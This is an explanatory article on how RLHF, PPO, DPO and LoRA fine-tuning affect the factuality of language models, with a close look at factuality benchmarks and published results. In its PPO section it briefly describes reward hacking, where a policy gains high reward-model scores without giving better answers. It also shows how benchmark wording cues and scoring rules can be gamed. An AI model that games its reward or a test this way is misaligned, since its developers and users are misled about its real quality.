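# How RLHF and PPO fine-tuning affect the factuality of language models, and whether low-rank adaptation limits the damage

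## What are RLHF, PPO and low-rank adaptation?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers of chat assistants still use it to make answers more helpful. It may also reduce their factuality, the degree to which the checkable claims in a text agree with the facts. Several research groups have found that models state more falsehoods after this kind of training than before it.

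Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of running the same training with fewer computing resources. It keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, reported that LoRA largely removed the loss of factuality that came with PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm. To judge whether that is plausible, we need to know what each part of the training method constrains and what it leaves free to change.

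### From pretraining to a reward model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining sets the network's billions of weights by making it predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. A pretrained model has absorbed a lot of information but hasn't been trained specifically to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then produces text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

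Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this. People write good responses to sample prompts, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those responses, token by token. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, but on different text. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built from the pretrained model GPT-3. About 40 contractors worked on it, and the SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts.

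Comparing answers is easier than writing them, so the next stage collects comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine breaks down into 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. A reward model then learns to predict the choices. It is itself a language model, except that its last layer puts out a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such scores into a probability. If y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one, then

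P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), averaged over all the pairs. Raters are then predicted to choose an answer 73% of the time if it scores one point higher than the alternative, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. Adding ten to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference between scores. A score therefore has no natural zero and is meaningful only as a prediction of how often raters would pick that answer over another.

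Human preference is also a noisy signal. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on their choices predicted those choices about 72% of the time.

### PPO and the KL penalty

In the last stage of RLHF, the language model being trained, usually called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between two phases. In the rollout phase, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each answer. In the optimisation phase, training adjusts the weights to make tokens that turned out better than expected more probable and those that turned out worse less probable.

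PPO measures how much better than expected a token turned out with a number called the advantage, written Â. A raw score of two points could be poor for an easy prompt and excellent for a hard one, so PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the answer's reward from the text so far. A token's advantage is roughly the reward that followed it minus the value model's prediction.

Rollouts are expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch before it collects a new one. Too many steps on the same answers can wreck the policy. The clipped objective guards against that:

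L = average of min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ), where ρ = π(token) / π_old(token).

Here π(token) is the probability that the current policy gives to a token in its context, and π_old(token) is the probability at the time of the rollout, so ρ starts at 1. With ε = 0.2, the value used for InstructGPT, the objective stops rising once ρ reaches 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage, or once it falls to 0.8 for a token with a negative advantage. If an update has made a good token less likely or a bad one more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient pushes the probability back. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The second average was negative because training went badly wrong on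 one task.

Clipping restrains each round and has no memory of where the policy began. Ten rounds that each raise a probability by a fifth multiply it by six, and the InstructGPT run had about 500 rounds. Over that distance the policy can reach kinds of text on which the reward model had no training data and its scores mean little. Researchers speak of reward hacking when a policy collects high scores this way without giving better answers. The standard remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference policy, and to subtract a charge for moving away from it:

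R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

The log ratio, averaged over answers sampled from the policy, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference. This average is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The log ratio for a single answer can be negative, which turns the penalty into a small bonus. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, each token receives its own penalty, while the reward model's score is added only at the last token.

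Ouyang et al. and Sun et al. both set β to 0.02. Suppose the policy writes a 200-token answer and the log ratio averages 0.1 per token, which means that a typical token is about 10% more probable under the policy than under the reference. The log ratios sum to 20, so the penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 reward points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, raters would choose an answer with a 0.4-point lead 60% of the time. At this β, the penalty is weak enough that a fairly slight gain in appeal offsets it, even though the policy is nearly 500 million times likelier than the reference to produce that exact answer.

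Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text well, because PPO alone had lowered its results on several public benchmarks. Most later open implementations of RLHF omit this term.

### DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, in which the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving for r gives the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss on the policy: −log σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] ). Training raises the probability of the preferred answer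 y₁ relative to the rejected answer y₂, measured against the reference, and β still controls how strongly the policy is held to the reference. Unlike PPO, DPO doesn't generate answers from the policy during training, so it learns only from claims already in its dataset, whereas PPO can reward a false claim that the policy has just made up.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the rollout and the clipping but drops the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in that paper), and the group's average score is used as the expected score. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is the answer's score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of 64 answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.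 GRPO also moves the KL term from the reward to the loss. It can use a learned reward model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO to align a general chat model with human preferences. Many recent projects replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, and some also drop the KL term; *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, does both. Lambert treats training with such a program, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a separate stage from SFT and preference fine-tuning. Findings from 2023 about PPO with a learned reward may not apply to it.

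### Low-rank adaptation

PPO, DPO and GRPO have different training objectives. LoRA determines which weights training can change, and it works with any of them. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead froze the pretrained weights and trained a correction that is added to them.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each one multiplies a vector h, a list of numbers that represents the text at one position. For a matrix W, LoRA computes

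h_out = ( W + (α/k) BA ) h_in.

W stays frozen. If W has d rows and d columns, then A has k rows and d columns, and B has d rows and k columns. The rank k is commonly 8 to 64, while d is in the thousands. A reduces the vector to k numbers and B expands them back to d, so the correction depends on the vector only through those k numbers. The constant α scales the result. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, one can add (α/k)BA to W, and the resulting model needs no more computation to run than the original.

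For a matrix of 4096 by 4096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A and B together hold 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Low-rank adaptation is based on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task takes only a simple change in its weights. Hu and colleagues found that even a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3 on the tasks they tried, which included turning questions into database queries. They did not expect such a small rank to work for every task, and gave a task in a different language from the pretraining data as a likely exception.

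A model of the GPT-3 type consists of many stacked blocks, each with six large matrices. Four belong to attention, which moves information between positions in the text: the query, key, value and output matrices. The other two form the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Any of the six can carry an adapter, the pair of matrices A and B. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, as did Sun and colleagues in their work with PPO. This choice could matter for factuality because researchers often conjecture that the feed-forward layers store factual knowledge, as Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) note in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*. Adapters on attention alone leave those layers unchanged but still alter their inputs.

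LoRA caught on because it saves memory. For every weight being trained, memory has to hold the weight, its gradient and two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser. Li and colleagues give a rule of thumb of about 16 GB of graphics memory per billion parameters for full fine-tuning. A frozen weight takes up only its own storage, typically two bytes. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the space its weights occupy at two bytes each. LoRA helps even more with PPO, which requires the policy, value model, reward model and reference model to be in memory together. Sun and colleagues used two processors for a job that needs eight with full fine-tuning. In a setup built on a seven-billion-parameter model, they trained 16.7 million parameters, about as many as one of the model's attention matrices contains.

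### A small adapter can make a large change

LoRA could change a model less than full fine-tuning in three senses: training could adjust fewer parameters, the weights could stay closer to their starting values, or the outputs could stay closer to the original model's. One of these does not guarantee the others, so adjusting fewer parameters does not by itself mean less damage.

LoRA's equation limits the number of trainable parameters and the rank of the correction, but not the correction's size, because the entries of A and B can still grow. Hu and colleagues measured a query matrix from the middle of GPT-3 after training, using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The original matrix had a norm of 61.95. The correction had a norm of 6.91 at rank 4 and 3.57 at rank 64, so the adapter with a sixteenth of the parameters changed the weights almost twice as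 much. This is one matrix in one model, but it shows that a lower rank does not guarantee a smaller change.

The size of a change in the weights is also a poor guide to how much the outputs change. In the same matrix, the rank-4 correction was about a ninth the size of the original. But the original had a norm of only 0.32 in the directions the correction acted on, so the correction amplified those directions more than twentyfold. Even a large correction has no effect on an input that A maps to zero. And if a model gives one birth year a probability of 51% and another 49%, a very small change can reverse which year is more likely.

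The KL penalty applies directly to the policy's outputs and doesn't limit changes to its weights. It is also computed only on the training prompts. If none of those prompts are about minor historical figures, for example, the policy's answers about those figures can drift without increasing the penalty.

Some evidence suggests that LoRA still keeps outputs closer to the original model's in practice. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, cite experiments on instruction tuning in which LoRA shifted the model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did. They also find LoRA highly sensitive to the learning rate, which suggests that the effect depends on the training settings as well as the rank. Sun and colleagues conjecture that LoRA also acts as a regulariser in PPO, holding the policy back much as a penalty would, but the equation alone does not establish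 this.

### Truth in the reward

The standard reward has two parts, neither of which measures whether a claim is true. The score r(x, y) is higher for answers that raters would prefer. The KL penalty grows as the policy departs from the reference, regardless of whether the change corrects an error or introduces one. Accuracy can affect the reward only if raters notice errors and mark answers down for them.

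How much human raters favour true answers depends on their knowledge, time and instructions. For the InstructGPT training data, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed the order for the final evaluations. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, observe that the popular open preference datasets are general-purpose and mostly crowd-sourced, with no explicit attention to trustworthiness. Raters do catch some falsehoods, so training on their approval could make a model's claims more accurate or less. If it makes them less accurate, does confining the training to a low-rank correction reduce the loss?

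## How is the factuality of generated text measured?

The choice of measure can affect whether fine-tuning seems to damage factuality and whether LoRA seems to help. A refusal to answer counts as a success on some tests and a failure on others. Some tests measure only the share of claims that are true, while others also reward the number of true claims. Preference fine-tuning can change the length of a model's answers and how often it refuses to answer, so it can change all of these scores without changing the factual knowledge stored in the model.

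### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Better pretraining doesn't necessarily fix this kind of error, because people often write the false answer, and a model that predicts human writing well gives it a high probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans dropped the questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437, then wrote 380 more without testing them. The set is deliberately hard, so a low score doesn't mean that a model is wrong that often in ordinary use.

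In the main version of the test, the model writes an answer and a person judges it. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful, and a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. With a standard prompt, 20% of the largest GPT-3 model's answers were truthful and 18% were both truthful and informative. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, 58% were truthful but only 21% were both, so nearly all of the improvement came from uninformative answers. Fine-tuning could also raise the truthfulness score by making such answers more common.

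Human judging is slow, so Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 model, GPT-judge, to label answers true or false. It matched the human label on 96% of the largest model's answers to the standard prompt, but on only 80% when a different prompt led the same model to write longer answers. GPT-judge marked some correct answers that included qualifications as false. A tuned model that writes longer and more careful answers could therefore lose points for true statements.

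The multiple-choice version needs no judge. Each question has several true and several false reference answers, and researchers compute the probability the model gives each one. The score, usually called MC2 in later work, is the true answers' share of the total probability. A stricter variant, MC1, offers one true answer and counts the question as correct only if the model gives that answer a higher probability than every false one. The chance score depends on how many true and false answers are listed. Choosing at random would score 20% on an MC1 question with one true and four false answers, and giving all answers equal probability would score 40% on an MC2 question with two true and three false. Lin and colleagues found that most of the models they tested scored below chance, which is possible because the false answers are popular ones.

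The wording of the answers can also reveal which ones are true. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. One cue is an opening negation such as "No", which *Judging by the cover* found in 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators responded with a binary-choice version that pairs one true answer with one false answer, of similar length and format where possible, so chance is 50%. They wrote that models in 2021 and 2022 had not made much use of such cues, but that models with different post-training might. This is a particular concern for studies of RLHF, because training that makes a model deny and hedge more could raise its multiple-choice score without improving its factual knowledge.

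Even a clean TruthfulQA score would cover only one kind of error. A model can stop repeating myths and still invent birth dates.

### Short answers and abstention

SimpleQA tests factual recall more directly. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Two people answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only questions on which the two agreed and for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. The researchers estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty, mostly because the questions are ambiguous or reputable sources conflict.

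A language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The authors read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades. Older tests often require an exact match instead, so they reject a valid answer if its wording isn't on the accepted list, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.

The third grade helps distinguish a model with less knowledge from one that guesses more. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% incorrectly, and declined 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% incorrectly, and declined 35%. GPT-4o gave more correct answers, but also far more incorrect ones.

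Wei and colleagues combine the results in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among those attempted. GPT-4o gets 38.4 and Claude 35.0. If a model attempts m of n questions and gets c right, the formula simplifies to

F = 2c / (n + m).

Attempting one more question raises this score, on average, if the chance of being right is above F/2. For GPT-4o that threshold is only 19%, so its score would rise even from guesses that are wrong four times out of five. The paper acknowledges that the F-score can encourage guessing and suggests an alternative that gives one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and minus p for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above p/(1 + p). With p = 1, the order of the two models reverses, with Claude scoring −7 and GPT-4o −23 per hundred questions.

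Accuracy among attempted questions has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise it by declining nearly everything. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated a published model trained to be more factual. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% before the training to 5.7% after it, which agrees with the published gain. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

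Most benchmarks don't distinguish between a wrong answer and no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) finds that the usual right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for "I don't know", and proposes stating in the test instructions how confident a model should be before it answers.

### Calibration

A model can follow an instruction like that only if it can roughly estimate when it is likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and found that accuracy rose with stated confidence but was well below it. They also asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. By this measure, OpenAI's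 o1-preview was roughly calibrated.

Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is different from factuality. A model that is right 5% of the time and always claims 5% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though 95% of its answers are wrong. Calibration matters here because fine-tuning could make a model overconfident without changing its accuracy, and a count of correct answers would miss that change.

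### FActScore

Short questions don't show how well a model does when it decides for itself which facts to include. For longer text, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the measure that Sun and colleagues went on to use in their test of LoRA with PPO. A whole response is rarely just true or false, and often a single sentence isn't either. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. FActScore therefore divides a response into atomic facts and computes the share that a chosen source supports:

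f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (number of atomic facts in y).

A model's FActScore is the average of f over all the prompts it answers. The FActScore paper used Wikipedia as the source and asked for biographies of 183 people. A sentence in the biography of the performer Ylona Garcia says that she has appeared in several television shows, and names three. It breaks down into eight atomic facts, including "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show". Wikipedia supports four of the eight and doesn't support two of her appearances. The annotators marked the other two as irrelevant, because whether a programme is a TV show doesn't matter if she wasn't in it. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so the sentence scores 50%.

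Human checking cost about $4 per biography. Annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the model, in the tenth of the data that two people labelled. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, an assistant with a search engine, 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision dropped from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure. Precision also fell over the course of a biography for all three models. So if training makes a model write longer biographies, its FActScore can go down even if its knowledge is unchanged.

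Almost all later studies use an automatic version. A language model splits the response into atomic facts, a search program finds five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and another model judges whether each fact is true given those passages. For each of the three models, Min and colleagues found a version of this checker that came within two points of the human score, but it wasn't the same version each time. One based on Llama was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT and 9.9 for Perplexity. One that used ChatGPT as the judge was off by 6.8 points for ChatGPT and 0.8 for Perplexity. ChatGPT was the better judge of individual facts, but most of its errors were accepting false facts as true, which inflated the total. The Llama version made more errors, but they largely cancelled out.

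The choice of checker can change a close ranking. The software's documentation, on ecosyste.ms' *FActScore* page, gives scores from both checkers for 12 models. GPT-4 scores higher than ChatGPT with one checker (73.1 to 71.6) and lower with the other (59.9 to 60.4). The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99, so large differences between models are probably reliable, but differences of a point or two are not. Comparisons between scores from different checkers are also unreliable.

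FActScore doesn't measure how much a model leaves out. The average excludes prompts that the model declines to answer, and a response with only three facts can score 100% if all three are correct. The software partly corrects for this by lowering the score of any response with fewer than ten facts, or roughly two sentences. Longer answers get no extra credit beyond ten facts. Users can switch off this penalty, which isn't part of the original definition, so published FActScores may not be comparable. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts next to the score. Their method is still in use, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version.

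### Giving credit for more facts

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), from 2024, extends the approach beyond biographies. It comes with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers. SAFE splits a response into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, drops claims that aren't relevant and checks the rest with Google searches. Its main contribution to later work is a score, F1@K, that takes account of length. Suppose a response makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them. Then

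precision P = S/T, recall R = min(1, S/K), and F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

K is the number of supported claims that a reader is supposed to want. Beyond that number, more true claims don't improve recall.

Suppose two responses answer the same question. Response A makes 10 claims, 8 of them correct, and Response B makes 30, 18 of them correct.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 8 | 18 |
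| False claims | 2 | 12 |
| Precision | 80% | 60% |
| Recall at K = 20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| F1 at K = 20 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| F1 at K = 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

A has the higher precision, but B has a clearly higher F1 at K = 20, although it contains six times as many falsehoods. At K = 10, A has the higher F1; the order changes between K = 11 and K = 12. If A were a model's typical answer before fine-tuning and B its typical answer afterwards, one researcher could correctly report that training had lowered factuality by 20 points, using precision, and another could correctly report a large gain, using F1 at K = 20.

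As long as S is no greater than K, F1@K equals 2S/(T + K), which has the same form as the SimpleQA F-score. On average, adding a claim to response A raises its precision only if the claim is more than 80% likely to be true, but raises its F1 at K = 20 if that likelihood is more than 27%. Training or selecting a model on F1@K therefore rewards including some claims that are probably false, as the SimpleQA F-score does.

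Published results show the same differences between measures. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that, on LongFact, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but an F1 of only 73.5 at K = 64. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 was 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. In an extreme case from Amatya and colleagues, training had reduced a model's biographies to about one word. That model had the highest precision of the six they compared, but an F1 below 0.04.

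*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) kept F1@K but changed how claims are extracted. FActScore and SAFE try to check everything, including jokes, advice and statements such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only claims about events or states that a reliable source could confirm. It reads each sentence with its neighbours so that it can replace pronouns such as "his" with names, then checks each claim against up to ten search results. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

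VeriScore is one of the main measures in current research. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the original VeriScore method with GPT-5 as the checker, and *FactCorrector* (2026) defines long-form factuality with VeriScore's F1@K.

The choice of K is a weak point of the F1 score. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models under comparison, so a model's score depends on its competitors. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same set of biographies with values of K taken from different groups of models, the F1 was 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes measuring recall against a list of facts taken from documents about the question. This would also avoid treating all true claims as equally useful, as a fixed K does.

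Irrelevant claims are common. When Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. Nearly all of those claims were true and raised its score. For models that wrote long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. The true effect is probably smaller, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

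### Errors of automatic checkers

A claim labeled "unsupported" may still be true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%, usually because they didn't mention some part of the claim. VeriScore puts the inconclusive claims in the same category as the contradicted ones. FActScore has a similar problem with facts that are missing from Wikipedia. Min and colleagues checked 30 facts about little-known people that FActScore had rejected and found support for three of them elsewhere on the web.

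The choice of evidence can therefore matter more than the choice of model. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, biographies written by an untrained Llama model had a precision of 35% against web search and 14% against Wikipedia. No training method they tested on long answers changed precision by nearly that much, except one that left a model's answers almost empty.

Two authors also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore's verdicts matched them on 84% of claims. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it makes models look less factual than they are. If those rates held for all claims, a measured precision of 35% would mean that about 57% of the claims were true. This estimate is rough because the sample was balanced between accepted and rejected claims and excluded those the two authors disagreed about.

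Checkers make errors both in finding evidence and in judging it. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors by their best judge of individual facts and found that in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found that judgment was the larger problem when the evidence was easy to find, since the checker had all of the reference evidence in 56 of 62 errors. With a full, realistic collection of documents, missing evidence became the larger problem again. The evidence was absent from the collection in 37 errors, the search failed to find it in 28, and the checker had it in 20. More elaborate systems have the same two faults. In *DeepFact* (2026), a checker that searches the research literature missed important evidence in some cases and misread a nuance in others. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes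 that no existing measure is at once robust, general and efficient.

How much this matters for a before-and-after comparison depends on whether the checker treats both models alike. Suppose it accepts a share a of true claims and a share b of false ones. If the true precision is p, the measured precision is

b + (a − b)p.

With a = 0.80 and b = 0.05, a real drop in precision from 60% to 50% is measured as a drop from 50% to 42.5%. The measured loss is too small, but its direction is right. Now suppose that real precision stays at 60%, but fine-tuning leads the model to include more obscure details, for which evidence is harder to find. If a falls to 0.70, measured precision falls from 50% to 44%, even though real precision hasn't changed. Using the same prompts and checker for both models doesn't remove this error. Detecting it requires checking a sample of each model's claims by hand.

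## Do models become less factual after preference fine-tuning?

Some models become less factual after preference fine-tuning, and others become more truthful. In the studies that tested each stage separately and found a loss, most of the loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before the preference stage began. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the training data and in what researchers counted as an error.

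A before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning only if it starts from the SFT model, because a comparison that starts from the pretrained model also includes the effect of SFT.

The pretrained model is also an awkward baseline because it doesn't reliably answer a question given on its own. Researchers usually put a few worked examples before the question (few-shot prompting), and the model tends to copy their length and style. A tuned model gets only the question, so some of the change measured at SFT may come from the difference in prompts.

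### A fall on multiple-choice questions

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned three open Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-7B. They used Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two responses. They first used SFT to train the models to imitate the chosen responses, then applied either PPO or DPO. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% relative to its starting value, and most of the drop occurred during SFT.

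An earlier version of the paper, which covered Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, reports low absolute scores. The largest model fell from 37.9% before fine-tuning to 25.6% after SFT and 24.2% after PPO, so SFT accounted for about nine-tenths of the loss. The 2.8-billion-parameter model fell from 36.8% to 13.8% and then 10.2%. The questions typically had about five options, so guessing would score around 20%. After PPO, the largest model was slightly above that level and the 2.8-billion-parameter model was well below it.

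The two smallest models scored exactly zero on TruthfulQA after SFT, more likely because they didn't answer in the required form than because they chose popular false answers. Such answers can pull a score below chance, but choosing at random would have got about 160 of the 817 questions right. The prompt asked the model to repeat the correct option, so a model that started a conversation instead could not score. In the final version, the researchers checked how often the models repeated one of the options before training, and the rate ranged from 92% for the smallest to 100% for Llama-7B. They didn't report this rate for the tuned models, which had just learned to imitate chat.

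Even a well-formed answer could be ambiguous. One question in the paper's appendix is whether more people are alive today or have died in the past. The sample response gives the number of the correct option but the wording of a wrong one.

The DPO models in the earlier version scored 34.1% and 30.5%, far above the SFT models of the same sizes. The DPO models had probably not gone through SFT first, so their scores don't show what DPO does to an SFT model. Model sizes are also hard to compare, because in the final version the SFT learning rate was fifty times higher for the smallest Pythia model than for the largest. Any difference between those two models could come from the learning rate instead of their size.

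Li and colleagues also used influence functions to estimate which training examples had caused the changes. These functions approximate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted for more. For truthfulness in the largest Pythia model, a small number of SFT examples accounted for most of the estimated effect. The researchers suggest that developers could find and remove such examples, but they did not retrain a model to test this. To make the estimate feasible, they replaced each weight change from full fine-tuning with a rank-4 approximation, as if LoRA had produced it.

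This study gives good evidence that training on general preference data can lower a model's TruthfulQA score. It gives much weaker evidence that the models became less factual, because a model that stopped following the test format would also score lower.

### Longer biographies with more errors

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested the factuality of free text after each training stage in a much larger model, starting from the pretrained Llama-2 70B. SFT used 3,200 instructions from the Open Assistant project, each with its best human-written response. The SFT model then wrote four answers to each of 20,000 further instructions and graded how well each answer followed the instruction. DPO trained the model on preference pairs built from those grades. Because no human rated the answers, the experiment tests preference fine-tuning in general rather than RLHF in the strict sense.

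The main test used the 183 biographies from the FActScore paper. The researchers added 241 fact-based instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of helpfulness, and 141 knowledge questions from the FAVA collection. They switched off FActScore's penalty for short answers. Each cell below shows the FActScore, followed by the average numbers of correct and incorrect facts per response.

| Llama-2 70B | Biographies | AlpacaEval, fact-based | FAVA |
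|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, five examples in the prompt | 53.1 (15.3 right, 13.5 wrong) | not tested | not tested |
| SFT | 44.7 (21.1 right, 26.8 wrong) | 38.6 (16.7 right, 29.0 wrong) | 54.4 (21.2 right, 25.8 wrong) |
| SFT, then DPO | 42.3 (24.6 right, 35.0 wrong) | 41.6 (22.9 right, 34.6 wrong) | 52.9 (28.1 right, 26.8 wrong) |
| Factuality-aware SFT and DPO | 47.9 (25.9 right, 28.5 wrong) | 48.7 (24.1 right, 25.5 wrong) | 58.9 (29.0 right, 22.2 wrong) |
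| Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own assistant | 33.2 (23.4 right, 43.6 wrong) | 39.3 (22.3 right, 36.4 wrong) | 47.5 (28.0 right, 31.3 wrong) |

On biographies, the score fell by 8.4 points at SFT and by another 2.4 at DPO. The average number of errors per biography rose from 13.5 to 26.8 at SFT and to 35.0 after DPO. The number of correct facts also rose, because the model wrote more at each stage. SFT added about 19 facts to the average biography and DPO added about 12 more. On balance, 30% of the facts added at each stage were correct, a lower share than in what the model had written before.

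Whether that is a loss depends on how much a reader wants to know. A rough F1@K, calculated from these average counts, falls at each stage when K is 20, from 0.63 to 0.61 to 0.58, but rises when K is 30, from 0.52 to 0.54 to 0.55. A reader who needs every statement to be true is clearly worse off with the tuned model.

The fall at SFT also reflects a change of prompt. The pretrained model's prompt included five example biographies, and it wrote about 29 facts in the same style, while the SFT model received only the request and wrote about 48. In another run from the paper, the researchers did SFT on answers that the pretrained model had written itself, and the biography score was 48.5, 3.8 points higher than after SFT on the human answers. So the content of the SFT data accounts for a large part of the 8.4-point fall, and the rest could come from the prompt, the greater length or SFT itself.

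The other two question sets do not show a consistent loss at the preference stage. On the fact-based AlpacaEval instructions, DPO raised the score from 38.6 to 41.6. Slightly more than half of the added facts were correct, which was better than the model's earlier average. On FAVA the score fell by 1.5 points, although DPO added seven correct facts per answer and only one error. This can happen because FActScore gives short and long answers equal weight. Pooling all the facts in the FAVA answers would instead raise precision from 45% before DPO to 51% after it.

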